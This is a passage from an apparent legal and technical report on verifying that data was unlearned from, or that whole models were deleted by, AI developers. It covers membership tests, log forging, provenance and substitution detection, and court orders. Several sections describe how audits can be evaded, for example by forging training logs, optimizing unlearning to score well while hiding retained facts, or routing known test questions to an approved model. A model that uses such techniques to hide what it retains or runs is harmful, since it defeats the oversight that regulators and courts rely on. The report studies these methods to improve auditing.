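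Here b is the number of examples in the batch, η is the step size, and each g is the direction of weight change that increases the error on one example fastest.

Different batches of records can produce the same average change to a weight. If a disputed record would raise a weight by 5 and another record would raise it by 3, the average increase is 4. Two other records that would raise it by 2 and 6 give the same average. A developer that wanted to keep its model could therefore do what Thudi and colleagues call forging: go through its training log, find every batch with the disputed record, and swap in a batch without it that produces nearly the same step. The edited log leads to the same final weights but doesn't include the record.

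Forging gets easier as batches grow, because averages over many examples tend to resemble one another. By a standard inequality, the chance that a random batch's step differs from the typical step by ε or more is at most

σ² / (bε²),

where σ² measures how much the steps for single examples vary. If σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 examples and 1% for batches of 10,000. In an experiment with a small network that reads handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found replacement batches whose steps differed from the originals by only about a millionth.

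A developer therefore can't use the finished weights to prove that it left a record out. A dishonest developer could leave its model unchanged and correctly say that someone could have reached the same weights without the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether the developer ran a particular procedure.

This result is less helpful to a developer accused of keeping data than it may seem, because weights can be excellent evidence that data is present even though they can't prove that it is absent. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, can reproduce large parts of the first Harry Potter book, and no judge would believe it learned them from other books.

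### What records of training add

A training log lists the batches of data and includes copies of the weights saved during training. An expert can rerun some of the steps and check that each leads to the next saved copy, allowing for tiny differences because computers round numbers differently. This check isn't convincing, because the developer has the original log and all the data, which is everything it needs to forge a log.

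Forging a log well is harder than the theory suggests, because the replacement batch has to match the original step for all the weights at once. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that current methods don't match closely enough, so a verifier can easily detect the forgery. The mathematical analysis in *The Measure of Deception* (2025) also suggests that forging is difficult. A log that an expert can rerun is therefore good evidence for now, although forgeries may improve.

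A safer approach is for the developer to commit to a record of its training data before it has a reason to cheat. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes that developers do this and then generate zero-knowledge proofs as training proceeds. Such proofs let a developer convince an auditor that it ran the agreed calculation without revealing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies them to unlearning and adds defences against two known methods of forging. Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that issues a signed report of which program it loaded.

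Neither proofs of unlearning nor enclaves are ready for the largest models. According to *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025), the proofs become very large and slow, and most enclaves have too little memory. A proof about the unlearning step also can't show what data went into the model if the developer made no commitment before the original training.

### Membership tests

Without reliable records, an expert can test whether the model behaves as if it was trained on a particular text. A model usually predicts text from its training data better than similar text it wasn't trained on. A membership test measures how well the model predicts the text and reports a match if the prediction is good enough.

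Suppose that such a test has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 5%. In other words, it reports a match for 1% of books the model never trained on and for 5% of those it did. A developer says that it has removed a novel, and the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the novel's influence is still there. The test comes back negative. The chance that the influence remains is now

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 49%.

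The judge has learned almost nothing from the negative result, because the test would probably have been negative either way. A positive result would have raised the chance to about 83%.

Although the same test is too weak to support a verdict about one novel, it can support one about a publisher's catalogue of 1,000 books. The test should report about 50 matches if the developer has removed none of the books from the weights, and about 10 if the developer has removed them all. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap if the results for different books are independent.

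These calculations assume that the expert knows the false-alarm rate, but *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* (2024) argues that the rate usually can't be measured. The expert would need books that were not in the training data but resemble the disputed book in every other way. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often raise false alarms for records similar to the training data. It also describes how a defendant could use this in court to discredit the expert. A match for the novel proves little if the test also reports a match for the novelist's unpublished sequel.

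*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should judge such tests by how many training records they detect at very low false-alarm rates, such as 0.1%. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard. The paper's own test detected about ten times as many, but a court would still need to know that the false-alarm rate holds for the records in dispute.

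A claimant who plans ahead can run a test with a known false-alarm rate. Suppose a publisher writes 1,000 random sentences, picks one at random to hide in an online edition, and keeps the other 999 secret. If a model never trained on that edition, each sentence is equally likely to look the most familiar to it, so the hidden one has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* also accepts evidence from watermarks and from extracting the text itself. But hidden sentences can't help with books that developers have already collected, and a developer that recognised the sentence could suppress it while leaving the rest of the book in the model.

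### An audit that tests its own test

In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) made the most careful attempt to turn such tests into a verdict. They took two small language models, with about 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights, trained them further on 1,000 records, and treated 200 of these as records to delete. They then repeated the further training without the 200, which gave them a comparison model that they knew had not used those records at this stage. They did this three times for each model with abstracts of scientific papers and three times with passages from books.

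Gulati and Wunder argue that a verdict on unlearning must keep six questions apart.

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| **Current membership:** does the model treat the deleted records differently from comparable records it never trained on? | The current model's probabilities, and a retrained model to validate the comparison |
| **Deletion history:** does the change between versions reveal which records the developer targeted? | Both versions |
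| **Targeted shift:** did the model's predictions of the deleted records change as they would after retraining, while its predictions of other records stayed about the same? | Both versions and a retrained model |
| **Utility:** does the model still predict other text well? | Both versions |
| **Detector capability:** how well does the test pick out deleted records? | Records whose status the tester already knows |
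| **Detector access:** what does the test itself require? | Anything from one version's outputs to both versions' weights |

They first ran the membership test on the retrained models. A score of 0.5 means the test can't separate the deleted records from the comparison records, and 0 or 1 means it separates them perfectly. The retrained models' further training had never included the deleted records, so they should have scored about 0.5. Both models did score close to that on the scientific abstracts, at about 0.47, but they scored 0.12 and 0.26 on the books.

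The test would have found that deletion had failed in models where it had succeeded perfectly. The comparison books probably caused this error because they differed from the deleted ones in other ways. When Gulati and Wunder used comparison books from the same source for one of the models, its score rose from 0.26 to 0.52. An expert who had not checked the test against a retrained model would have had no warning of this mistake.

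Next, they tried three unlearning methods. To pass, an altered model had to score between 0.45 and 0.55 on membership. Its error on the deleted records had to rise by at least half as much as retraining would raise it, and its error on the other records could change by no more than a fifth of that amount. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, could rise by no more than 10%.

None of the tested settings passed on the scientific abstracts, the only collection where the original membership test was valid. The retrained models passed every time. Four settings of one method had good average membership scores, and a regulator that looked only at membership would have approved the resulting models. But the scores were good only because the method had wrecked the models. Their perplexity on text they were supposed to keep was between 13 and 49 million times as high as before.

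An expert with both versions of the model can also work out which records the developer deleted. After retraining, two detectors scored above 0.99 at this. One used only the change in prediction error between the versions, while the other also used the weights but was no better overall. A court could therefore get much of this evidence without letting the expert inspect the weights.

A score of 0.99 still allows many mistakes when deletions are rare. If one record was deleted for every 100 kept, Gulati and Wunder estimate that only 37% to 79% of the records flagged by these detectors would have been deleted. The detectors also create a privacy risk because an insider with both versions could use them to find out who had asked for erasure.

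The study is small, and it concerns deleting data that was added in further training. In most disputes, the data went into the original training of a much larger model, and making the comparison model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Gulati and Wunder don't claim that their thresholds would apply to such cases, or that other settings of the three methods would fail.

### Data that comes back

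Other audits look for information that a model no longer reveals in ordinary use. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 400 people and trained models with 7 and 8 billion weights to memorise their personal details. They then applied five unlearning methods. After one method, the model answered questions about the deleted postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers recovered about 97% of those postcodes using full access to the model.

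They had no such success with a retrained model, so they were not just guessing well. However, the deleted set contained only five people's postcodes, so the 97% figure is less precise than it sounds. Another method, negative preference optimization, resisted recovery better but still left traces.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 publicly available models. Researchers had used eight unlearning methods to try to make these models forget facts about invented authors. Song and colleagues checked whether an author's name was still accessible in a model's middle layers when the model didn't give the name in its answer. In 85% of the models, the name was more accessible than in a model trained without those authors. On a scale from 0 for that comparison model to 1 for the original model before unlearning, the median accessibility was 0.69.

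A trace inside a model might be harmless if nobody could use it. Song and colleagues therefore retrained some of the models on facts about a few of the forgotten authors, then asked the models about the others. If the facts about those other authors were gone, this training should not have restored them. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers gave the comparison model the same training.

Facts returned sooner in models with higher scores, with a correlation of −0.70 between the score and the number of training steps needed. The score was less strongly correlated with how many facts returned, at 0.35, and at only 0.18 among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, which are the models a developer would show a court. The score also couldn't predict which facts would return, so it wouldn't help someone who wanted to know about one address.

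When the researchers trained models to get a better score, the score improved from 0.67 to 0.55 (lower is better), but the share of facts that returned rose from 28% to 39%. The training had hidden the information from the audit. A court that announced its exact test in advance would give developers an incentive to train for that test, so the expert should keep at least one test secret.

Removed information can also return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover removed content after further training on harmless data that doesn't include it. A developer could therefore pass an audit and then accidentally restore the novel with a routine update. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested the removal of hazardous knowledge from models with 3 to 32 billion weights. It found that on three of them, the methods that looked best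 before such training allowed the most knowledge to return afterward. On a model with 7 billion weights, scores that had fallen almost to the level of guessing rose again by about 27 percentage points.

Some unlearning holds up much better. In Song and colleagues' study, two methods let 70% to 80% of the facts return with some settings but at most 2.5% with others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a newer technique that consistently reduced how much returned, even when the models compared had initially forgotten equally well. A court should therefore ask for results from the model itself, including results after further training, rather than accept or reject the model based on the name of the unlearning method.

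In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) asked whether developers could design unlearning to produce evidence that data had been removed. They tested eleven unlearning methods on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights. None met all four of their requirements: removing the data, preserving the model's other abilities, hiding from outsiders which data had been removed, and letting the developer show a clear difference between the old and new versions.

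Their solution improves most of these results, but it would be a strange way to comply with an order to remove data, because the original model, which still contains the data, drafts each answer. The system then compares the probabilities that the original and new versions assign to the draft, and rejects it if the gap is too large. This is in effect an output filter, and the Munich court would presumably still find the songs in the original weights. The system also trains some models to widen the gap that the developer later presents as evidence. Given Song and colleagues' results, an auditor should want a different test as well.

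### Removal and suppression

Most methods that researchers call unlearning for generative models are designed for suppression rather than removal, according to Bogen and colleagues. Removal means that the data has no influence on the weights. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, whatever the weights contain, and neither one guarantees the other.

The postcodes are an example of suppression without removal. A model can also keep producing a character after the owner's images are removed. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something that looks like Mickey Mouse, because the training data included people's own photographs with the character in them. If Disney obtained an order to remove its images, a developer could comply completely and still have a model that draws a recognisable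 Mickey Mouse.

Personal data raises the same difficulty. A model might infer someone's health by combining details in a user's prompt with what it learned about similar people. Retraining without that person's records wouldn't prevent this. Whether the developer has complied depends on whether the order concerns using the records or disclosing the person's health.

Bogen and colleagues also doubt that a retrained model is a perfect standard. Somebody has to decide what to leave out, which for Spiderman might mean only official pictures, or also photographs of children in Halloween costumes. Because training involves chance, an expert would need several retrained models to distinguish an effect of the deleted data from ordinary variation, which multiplies the cost.

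### What an expert can show with each level of access

An order that requires proof of removal should specify what the expert gets to see, because this largely determines what the expert can show.

| Access | What the expert can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | The model still produces the material | Whether a clean result comes from removal, a filter or a refusal |
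| The current weights | Traces remain, or removed material returns after further training | Whether a better test would find more |
| The old and new versions | The disputed records changed more than others did | Whether the new version resembles a model that never used them |
| Both versions and a retrained model | The new version matches the retrained one on the chosen tests | How it behaves on other tests |
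| Training records that the expert can rerun | The developer followed its stated procedure without the listed files | Whether copies were missing from the list, or the records are a very good forgery |

Each kind of access has its own weakness, so the best evidence combines several. If the records show that the developer retrained the model without the novel, a membership test mainly checks for copies the developer missed. If the developer has only unlearned the novel, nearly all the evidence has to come from the tests, and the expert needs a retrained model to know whether those tests are valid.

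But a developer that has paid for a retrained model can release it and doesn't need to defend the unlearned one. Gulati and Wunder propose retraining only a limited number of times, to validate the tests, and then using the tests to judge cheaper methods on later requests. This could work well for a company that often trains small models on customers' data. For the most expensive models, an expert would probably have to validate the tests on much smaller models and hope that the results hold for the large ones.

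### Whether reasonable evidence is enough

People who favour unlearning can reply that courts rarely require conclusive proof. In most civil cases, a judge only has to decide what is more likely than not. Nobody can prove that a company has no paper copies of a stolen document either, but courts still order the company to return or destroy any copies it has.

Bogen and colleagues support part of this reply, despite their doubts about unlearning. They suggest that judges and regulators define reasonable best efforts for each setting, and that a company that meets this standard shouldn't face huge fines if its model still produces something similar. They also cite a 2019 ruling on the right to be forgotten, in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove links from its European search results, with measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage"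 users in the EU from reaching them. Google did not have to erase the underlying information.

That is a good argument against demanding mathematical certainty, but weak evidence still isn't enough. The negative membership test in the earlier example moved the judge only from 50% to 49%, which is no help under any standard of proof. A rerun of the training log, along with tests the expert has validated on a retrained model, could easily persuade a judge that removal was more likely than not. The Google ruling also concerned access to information, so it fits an order to suppress outputs better than an order to remove data from weights.

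Much depends on who has the burden of proof. A claimant who accuses a developer of contempt needs evidence that the data is still in the model, and the tests are fairly good at finding such evidence. If the developer has to show that it complied, as xAI had to show that Grok's safeguards worked, a lack of evidence counts against the developer. A court that wants developers to keep proper records should therefore put the burden of proof on them, at least for models they train after the order.

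The expert also needs the old version of the model, which the claimant may want the developer to destroy. A court could order the developer to delete every copy except one, which a neutral expert would keep until the audit is over. The court would then have to find out whether the developer had deleted the others.

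## Can anyone check that a model has been deleted?

A developer can erase a copy of its weights in seconds. Proving that the model is gone is much harder, because that claim covers every copy anywhere, including those the developer has forgotten. An inspector can disprove the claim by finding one copy, but a search that finds none rules out only the places searched.

Weights are very easy to copy for something so expensive to make. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up

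70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes.

A connection of one gigabit per second can send the 140-gigabyte model elsewhere in about 19 minutes. The model also fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a copy works as well as the original.

### Where the copies are

Even a company that wants to comply has a lot of copies to find.

| Where | Why a copy is there | What could show that it is gone |
|---|---|---|
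| Servers that answer users | Each group of machines loads its own copy | The service stops, and the cloud provider's records agree |
| Saved versions from training | Developers save the weights regularly in case a run crashes | A list of saved versions, checked against the storage system |
| Backups | The storage system makes them automatically | The backup schedule and deletion logs |
| Research machines | Engineers copy the weights for tests and experiments | Interviews and network logs |
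| Customers and partners | The developer licensed the model to them | Their own written confirmation |

A version saved in the last days of training may perform almost as well as the finished model. An order that covers only "the model" could leave that version untouched.

Suppose a company has 50 copies and its search finds each one with a probability of 99%. If the searches are independent, the chance that it finds them all is

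0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60%.

Backups also take time to erase. Sun and colleagues note that Google Cloud promises to erase all copies of a customer's data within 180 days of a request. Most of the FTC's orders gave companies 90 days to delete their models and swear that they had done so. A company that stored its weights with such a provider could delete them on the first day and swear in good faith that it had deleted them while a backup still existed.

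Encryption can make the search easier. If a company stores its weights only in encrypted form and later destroys the key, every encrypted copy becomes useless, even one on a forgotten backup. But the key may be only 32 bytes long, which makes it easy to copy, and the company has to decrypt the weights to run them. A regulator would still have to trust that nobody had kept the key or a decrypted copy.

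### Clarifai and the OkCupid photos

A recent case shows how little outsiders may learn about a deletion. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, founder of the face-recognition company Clarifai, wrote to a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid that OkCupid must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data". OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC, OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other information, and set no contractual limits on their use.

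The FTC's March 2026 settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas permanently forbids them to misrepresent how they collect, share or delete personal data. It imposes no compliance programme, as Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) points out, and the announced terms don't require anyone to delete anything. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* identifies Clarifai as the recipient of the data, but the FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing or name it in the announcement.

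Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the OKCupid data, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that any models built from the photos had also been deleted and that it had not given the data to anyone else. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

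As far as the reporting shows, the certification to the FTC covered the photos, while the statement about the models went only to Trahan's office. This could matter if the statement was false. Lying to a US federal agency is a crime, but the same law covers statements to Congress more narrowly and may not apply to an answer given to one member's office.

An outsider can confirm very little of this. Someone with a Clarifai account could check whether a particular product was still on sale. No outsider has published a copy of the old models to compare with the current ones, and Clarifai had up to twelve years to build new models from the old ones. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* adds that the models might survive elsewhere through licensing or derivative models. None of this suggests that Clarifai lied, since it could have deleted everything and still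 be unable to convince a sceptic.

### What a certificate is worth

A certificate is useful evidence only if companies that kept a copy would often refuse to sign. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that a company deleted everything. Every company that did so signs, and so do half of those that didn't. After the company signs, the chance that it really deleted everything is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 89%.

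If nine in ten of the companies that kept a copy would also sign, the figure is only 82%. How many would lie depends largely on the risk of discovery, which is much higher when 30 engineers know about the copy than when a founder secretly keeps it on a drive at home.

A regulator can get more from a certificate by asking for details. The company could list every known copy, say who deleted each one and when, and attach the storage provider's logs. Investigators can check this list against other records, and an engineer who knows of a copy missing from it can say so. Having to compile the list also makes an honest company search properly before anyone signs.

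### Which model is running behind a service

A model that still answers users after a court has ordered its deletion leaves more evidence than one kept in storage. An expert can ask the service and the old model the same questions and compare the answers. This requires someone to save a copy of the old model, or at least a large collection of its answers, before the deletion.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for two such tests. LLMmap sends a model carefully chosen questions and matches the answers to a library of known models. Model equality testing collects many answers from two models and checks whether they could plausibly come from the same one. The researchers set up six services of their own, three of which secretly ran a different model from the one they advertised. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest service in 3% of trials and missed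 a substitution in 5%. Model equality testing wrongly flagged an honest service in about 5% and missed a substitution in about 19%.

Eleven of the 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers failed when tested with LLMmap. Two resellers offered GPT-5 but returned answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

These error rates are low enough to justify an investigation but too high to settle whether a service has complied. Suppose 1,000 services claim to have replaced a forbidden model and ten of them haven't. LLMmap would catch nine or ten of those, but it would also flag about 30 services that had replaced the model, so only about one in four flagged services would be breaking the order.

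The tests also do worse when the provider tries to evade them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing, at distinguishing a model from a compressed version of itself. Model equality testing did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the permitted model.

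Outputs can also differ between services that honestly run the same model. Cai and colleagues put the same 100 questions to two open-weight models, both on their own machines and through commercial services. The outputs never matched exactly, even with all deliberate randomness switched off. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each token works much better than comparing text, but many providers don't reveal these probabilities, and a provider that wanted to hide a substitution could stop revealing them.

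A test that looks like ordinary use is harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one that works with natural questions and needs only one request per question.

An auditor can also prepare the models in advance. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give each approved model a small add-on that makes it favour a secret set of words when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor can later check a summary for those words without access to the provider's machines. The provider has to cooperate, and heavy rewriting of the summary weakens the signal. The method also checks only which model wrote the summary, so a dishonest provider might generate the answer with a forbidden model and the summary with an approved one.

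### Whether one model descends from another

A company could delete a model after using it to make another. The new model has different weights and may give different answers, so an expert has to look for patterns in its output that came from the deleted one.

The simplest test for whether a suspect model was made by further training the deleted one needs only ordinary access to both models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give both models the same random openings and count how often they produce the same next token. They then compare the suspect with unrelated models in the same way. If the suspect matches the deleted model on 600 of 1,000 openings and the closest unrelated model on 450, it probably descends from the deleted one.

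In a trial on more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the related pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged were related. The largest models had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and nobody was trying to hide that models were related. Nikolić and colleagues accept that a developer who knew about the test might defeat it by altering the model's output.

A more powerful test uses the order of the training data, which is normally random. A model predicts text it saw late in training slightly better than text it saw early, but an unrelated model should not show this pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried this test on more than 40 models that others had made by further training two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated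 model producing such a strong pattern was at most one in 100 million.

An expert can calculate the false-alarm rate exactly because it follows from the random shuffling. That removes the main weakness of ordinary membership tests in court. Three models with much weaker results had also become much worse at predicting text, which suggests that hiding a model's ancestry this way can damage the model.

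But the expert needs to know the order in which the original model saw its training data. In the usual dispute, a developer accuses someone else of copying its model and can supply this record itself. After a deletion order, the company under suspicion holds the record. A deletion order should therefore require the company to give the record to the regulator before deleting the weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer reluctant to reveal all its data could disclose the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

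An expert with both sets of weights can compare them directly. *modelDNA* (2026) compares a sample of the weights and was tested on 13 known descendants and 107 unrelated pairs, but it is designed not to classify compressed copies. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that extensive further training can weaken fingerprints based on weights. Its own method, which tracks how a model computes its answers, still gave a similarity close to 1 for every further-trained model in its experiments.

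Training a new model on the old one's outputs is harder to detect, because the new model never contained any of the old weights. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For a text y written by the deleted model, they calculate

score = (earlier version's error on y) − (suspect's error on y).

If the suspect learned from the deleted model, this score should be clearly higher for that model's texts than for texts by other candidates. The test detected 13 of 19 models that the researchers had trained on another model's outputs. It raised no false alarms in 19 trials when they set its threshold using the same source models, but five when they set it without the source model being tested. All six misses were among the seven models trained on outputs from Llama 3.3 70B.

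The test also needs the suspect model's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version. For models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, the test identified the source when the researchers had that reasoning, but its accuracy fell to zero when they had only the final answers. Many commercial services show users at most a summary of the reasoning, so an expert would need the developer's help.

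*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) describes another method, which achieved 100% accuracy in a small test but requires the expert to train a stand-in for each of the two models. *Watermark Basins* (2026) relies on a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the original developer put into its model's text. Further training on clean text can make the watermark harder to find in the new model's output, but an expert with the weights can still find it easily.

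All of these tests require a suspect model that someone can examine. They can show that a company is using a forbidden model or has built on it, but they can't find an unused copy in storage.

### Records that others can check

Better records could replace some of the trust that a certificate requires. The three main proposals are all better at showing what a company did than at showing that it kept nothing.

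One option is to keep a training log that an expert can rerun. After an order to delete a model and train a new one, the log could show that the new model started from random weights rather than the old ones. Storing 1,000 versions of a 70-billion-weight model takes 140 terabytes, which costs a few thousand dollars a month at typical cloud prices. Rerunning 1% of the training would cost about 1% of the original bill, or $780,000 for a model that cost $78 million to train.

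The old model's log would contain copies of its weights, so the court order has to cover those too. The company can keep the list of training examples and their sequence, which Kuditipudi and colleagues' test needs. The developers of Pythia and OLMo publish this information, but no large commercial developer appears to do so for its main models.

Independent checks can also catch honest mistakes. According to its documentation, one version of Pythia was trained on a collection of text with duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found very strong evidence that its developers had used the version with duplicates.

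Another proposal relies on chips with a secure enclave, which can sign a report that includes a short fingerprint of the weights it has loaded. If the fingerprint matches the approved model's, the chip is running that model. The regulator then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the service provider.

This protection seems to slow a model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protected version produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, about 3% fewer. Users waited 79 milliseconds for the first token instead of 68. The bigger obstacle is that providers have to adopt the system and publish enough about their software for others to interpret the reports.

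Apple uses a similar technique to let its customers' devices check the software on its AI servers, mainly to protect customers' data. No large developer appears to use it to prove to a regulator which weights it runs. Even if one did, the report would cover only the chips that issued it, and the company could run the forbidden model on an ordinary machine elsewhere.

The third proposal is to account for computing time. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

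6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

At 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic speed for one modern AI chip, this training takes about 4.4 million chip-hours. If a company claims to have retrained the model from scratch but its machines account for only a tenth of those chip-hours, it probably started from the old weights.

Running a model takes far less. The 140 gigabytes fit in the memory of two 80-gigabyte chips, which is 0.002% of the chips at a company that owns 100,000. No plausible accounting system would detect a discrepancy that small, and a copy that is only stored uses no computing time.

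In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record fingerprints of the weights they hold, so that inspectors could check those fingerprints against the training runs a company declares. This would require regular inspections and changes to the chips' software, and no large developer is known to have adopted it. The EU's AI Act already makes developers document how much computation they used for training, but developers supply those figures themselves.

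### Open-weight models

If a developer has published a model's weights, the regulator already knows that deleting the developer's copy won't remove the model. Meta said in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. Many of those were repeat downloads, but there is no list of everyone who still has a copy.

Taking a model off a public website makes it harder to find, though often not for long. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and other users soon posted copies there.

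When an organisation must erase personal data it has made public, Article 17 of the GDPR also requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data about the erasure request. What is reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. If a model's weights contain personal data, a developer that published the weights might have to post a notice and contact the companies it knows are using them, but it would not have to guarantee that those companies delete anything.

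Open weights make copies easier to recognise. Anyone can compare another model with the published file to test whether it is a copy or a derivative. A regulator could therefore search public platforms for both without the developer's help, but would miss any on private machines.

### Deleting a model that is also evidence

A developer may have a legal duty to keep something that another rule tells it to delete. OpenAI faced this conflict in May 2025, when Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in copyright cases brought by The New York Times and others, and the logs could show whether ChatGPT had reproduced the plaintiffs' articles.

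OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it, but for several months a court order required it to keep many of these conversations in separate storage. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June over OpenAI's objection that it broke the company's privacy promises. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. The court later made it hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

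European users have a right to erasure, and a US court order does not clearly fall under any of its exceptions. The exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law. OpenAI would probably have to rely on the exception for legal claims, and argue that a dispute about newspaper articles made it necessary to keep deleted conversations from so many people who were not involved in the case.

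The same conflict could arise over a model. The New York Times has asked for GPT models that incorporate its work to be destroyed, but those models are also the best evidence of what they memorised. If OpenAI deleted them before the trial, the newspaper could no longer test them. None of the 40 laws, standards and policies in Perez's survey fully specifies what must be preserved when someone stops a system.

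A court could avoid most of the conflict by requiring the steps in a set sequence. The developer would first give a neutral expert one encrypted copy of the weights and a record of the order in which the training data was used. It would then delete every other copy and certify this in detail. The expert could use the sealed copy to test whether the developer's later models were derived from it, and the judge would set a date for destroying that copy. Someone might try to steal the sealed copy of a dangerous model, so the court might split the key between two people. On the set date, the court would have one copy to account for, in a known place, and could send someone to watch its destruction.

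## How far a court can enforce an order against a model

A US court probably couldn't enforce an order to "make the model safe", because it doesn't state exactly what the developer must do. A specific order would, for example, require the developer to seal one copy of the model, delete the rest and destroy the sealed copy on a set date.

Federal Rule 65(d), reproduced in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, requires US injunctions to be specific, and appeals courts enforce this requirement. One trial judge ordered a Texas university to "preserve" its women's beach volleyball, bowling and golf teams during a lawsuit. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the university that the order was too vague. "Preserve" leaves open, for example, whether the university may cut a team's budget.

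A claimant can also lose a penalty because the order was vague. In 1966 a federal judge fined a dockworkers' union $100,000 a day for disobeying a decree that he had declined to clarify. The following year, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the decree was too vague to meet the rule and threw out the contempt finding.

Suppose a judge wants to stop an image generator from undressing people in photographs. An enforceable order might read:

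> From 1 March 2027, the defendant may not offer people in the United States any service that uses version 4.0 or 4.1 of its image model, or a model further trained from either, unless the service has passed the following test. A court-appointed expert will make 3,000 requests from ordinary accounts, using photographs of adults who have agreed to take part. The service fails if it produces any realistic image that shows someone undressed who was clothed in the photograph. The defendant must repeat the test before it changes the model or its filters.

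The company now knows which models the order covers, what they must not produce and when the ban starts. Passing the test would put the failure rate below about 0.1% for similar requests. If the company can't build a good enough filter, it can still comply by withdrawing the service.

The order still doesn't cover a new model trained on version 4.1's outputs, or use of the old models inside the company. Each term added to the order can close one gap, but a determined developer can look for another.

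### Contempt and the defence of impossibility

A party commits civil contempt by failing to take "all reasonable steps within the party's power" to obey a specific order. The federal appeals court in Epic's case against Apple applied this standard in an opinion reproduced in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026). The claimant needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. After a positive result in the earlier membership-test example, the chance that a novel still influenced the model rose to 83%. That might be enough in an ordinary civil case but not in a contempt hearing.

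A developer's sincere but unreasonable belief that it has complied with an order is no defence to contempt. But a court should not hold the developer in contempt if it acted in good faith on a reasonable reading of the order, which is another reason to write the order carefully.

Civil contempt is meant to make a party comply or to compensate its opponent. Criminal contempt punishes a completed violation, and it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for serious penalties, a jury. The difference affects how a US court can fine a developer. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a judge had announced a fine for each future violation by a striking union and later ordered it to pay $52 million to public bodies. The Supreme Court held that these fines were criminal. A preset fine of $10,000 for each forbidden image could face the same objection, but a daily fine that ends when the service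 passes its test probably wouldn't.

A party that can't comply with an order isn't in civil contempt, but it must produce evidence that it can't. A contempt hearing doesn't reopen the question of whether the judge should have issued the order, so a party that objects to the order must appeal or ask the judge to change it before the hearing.

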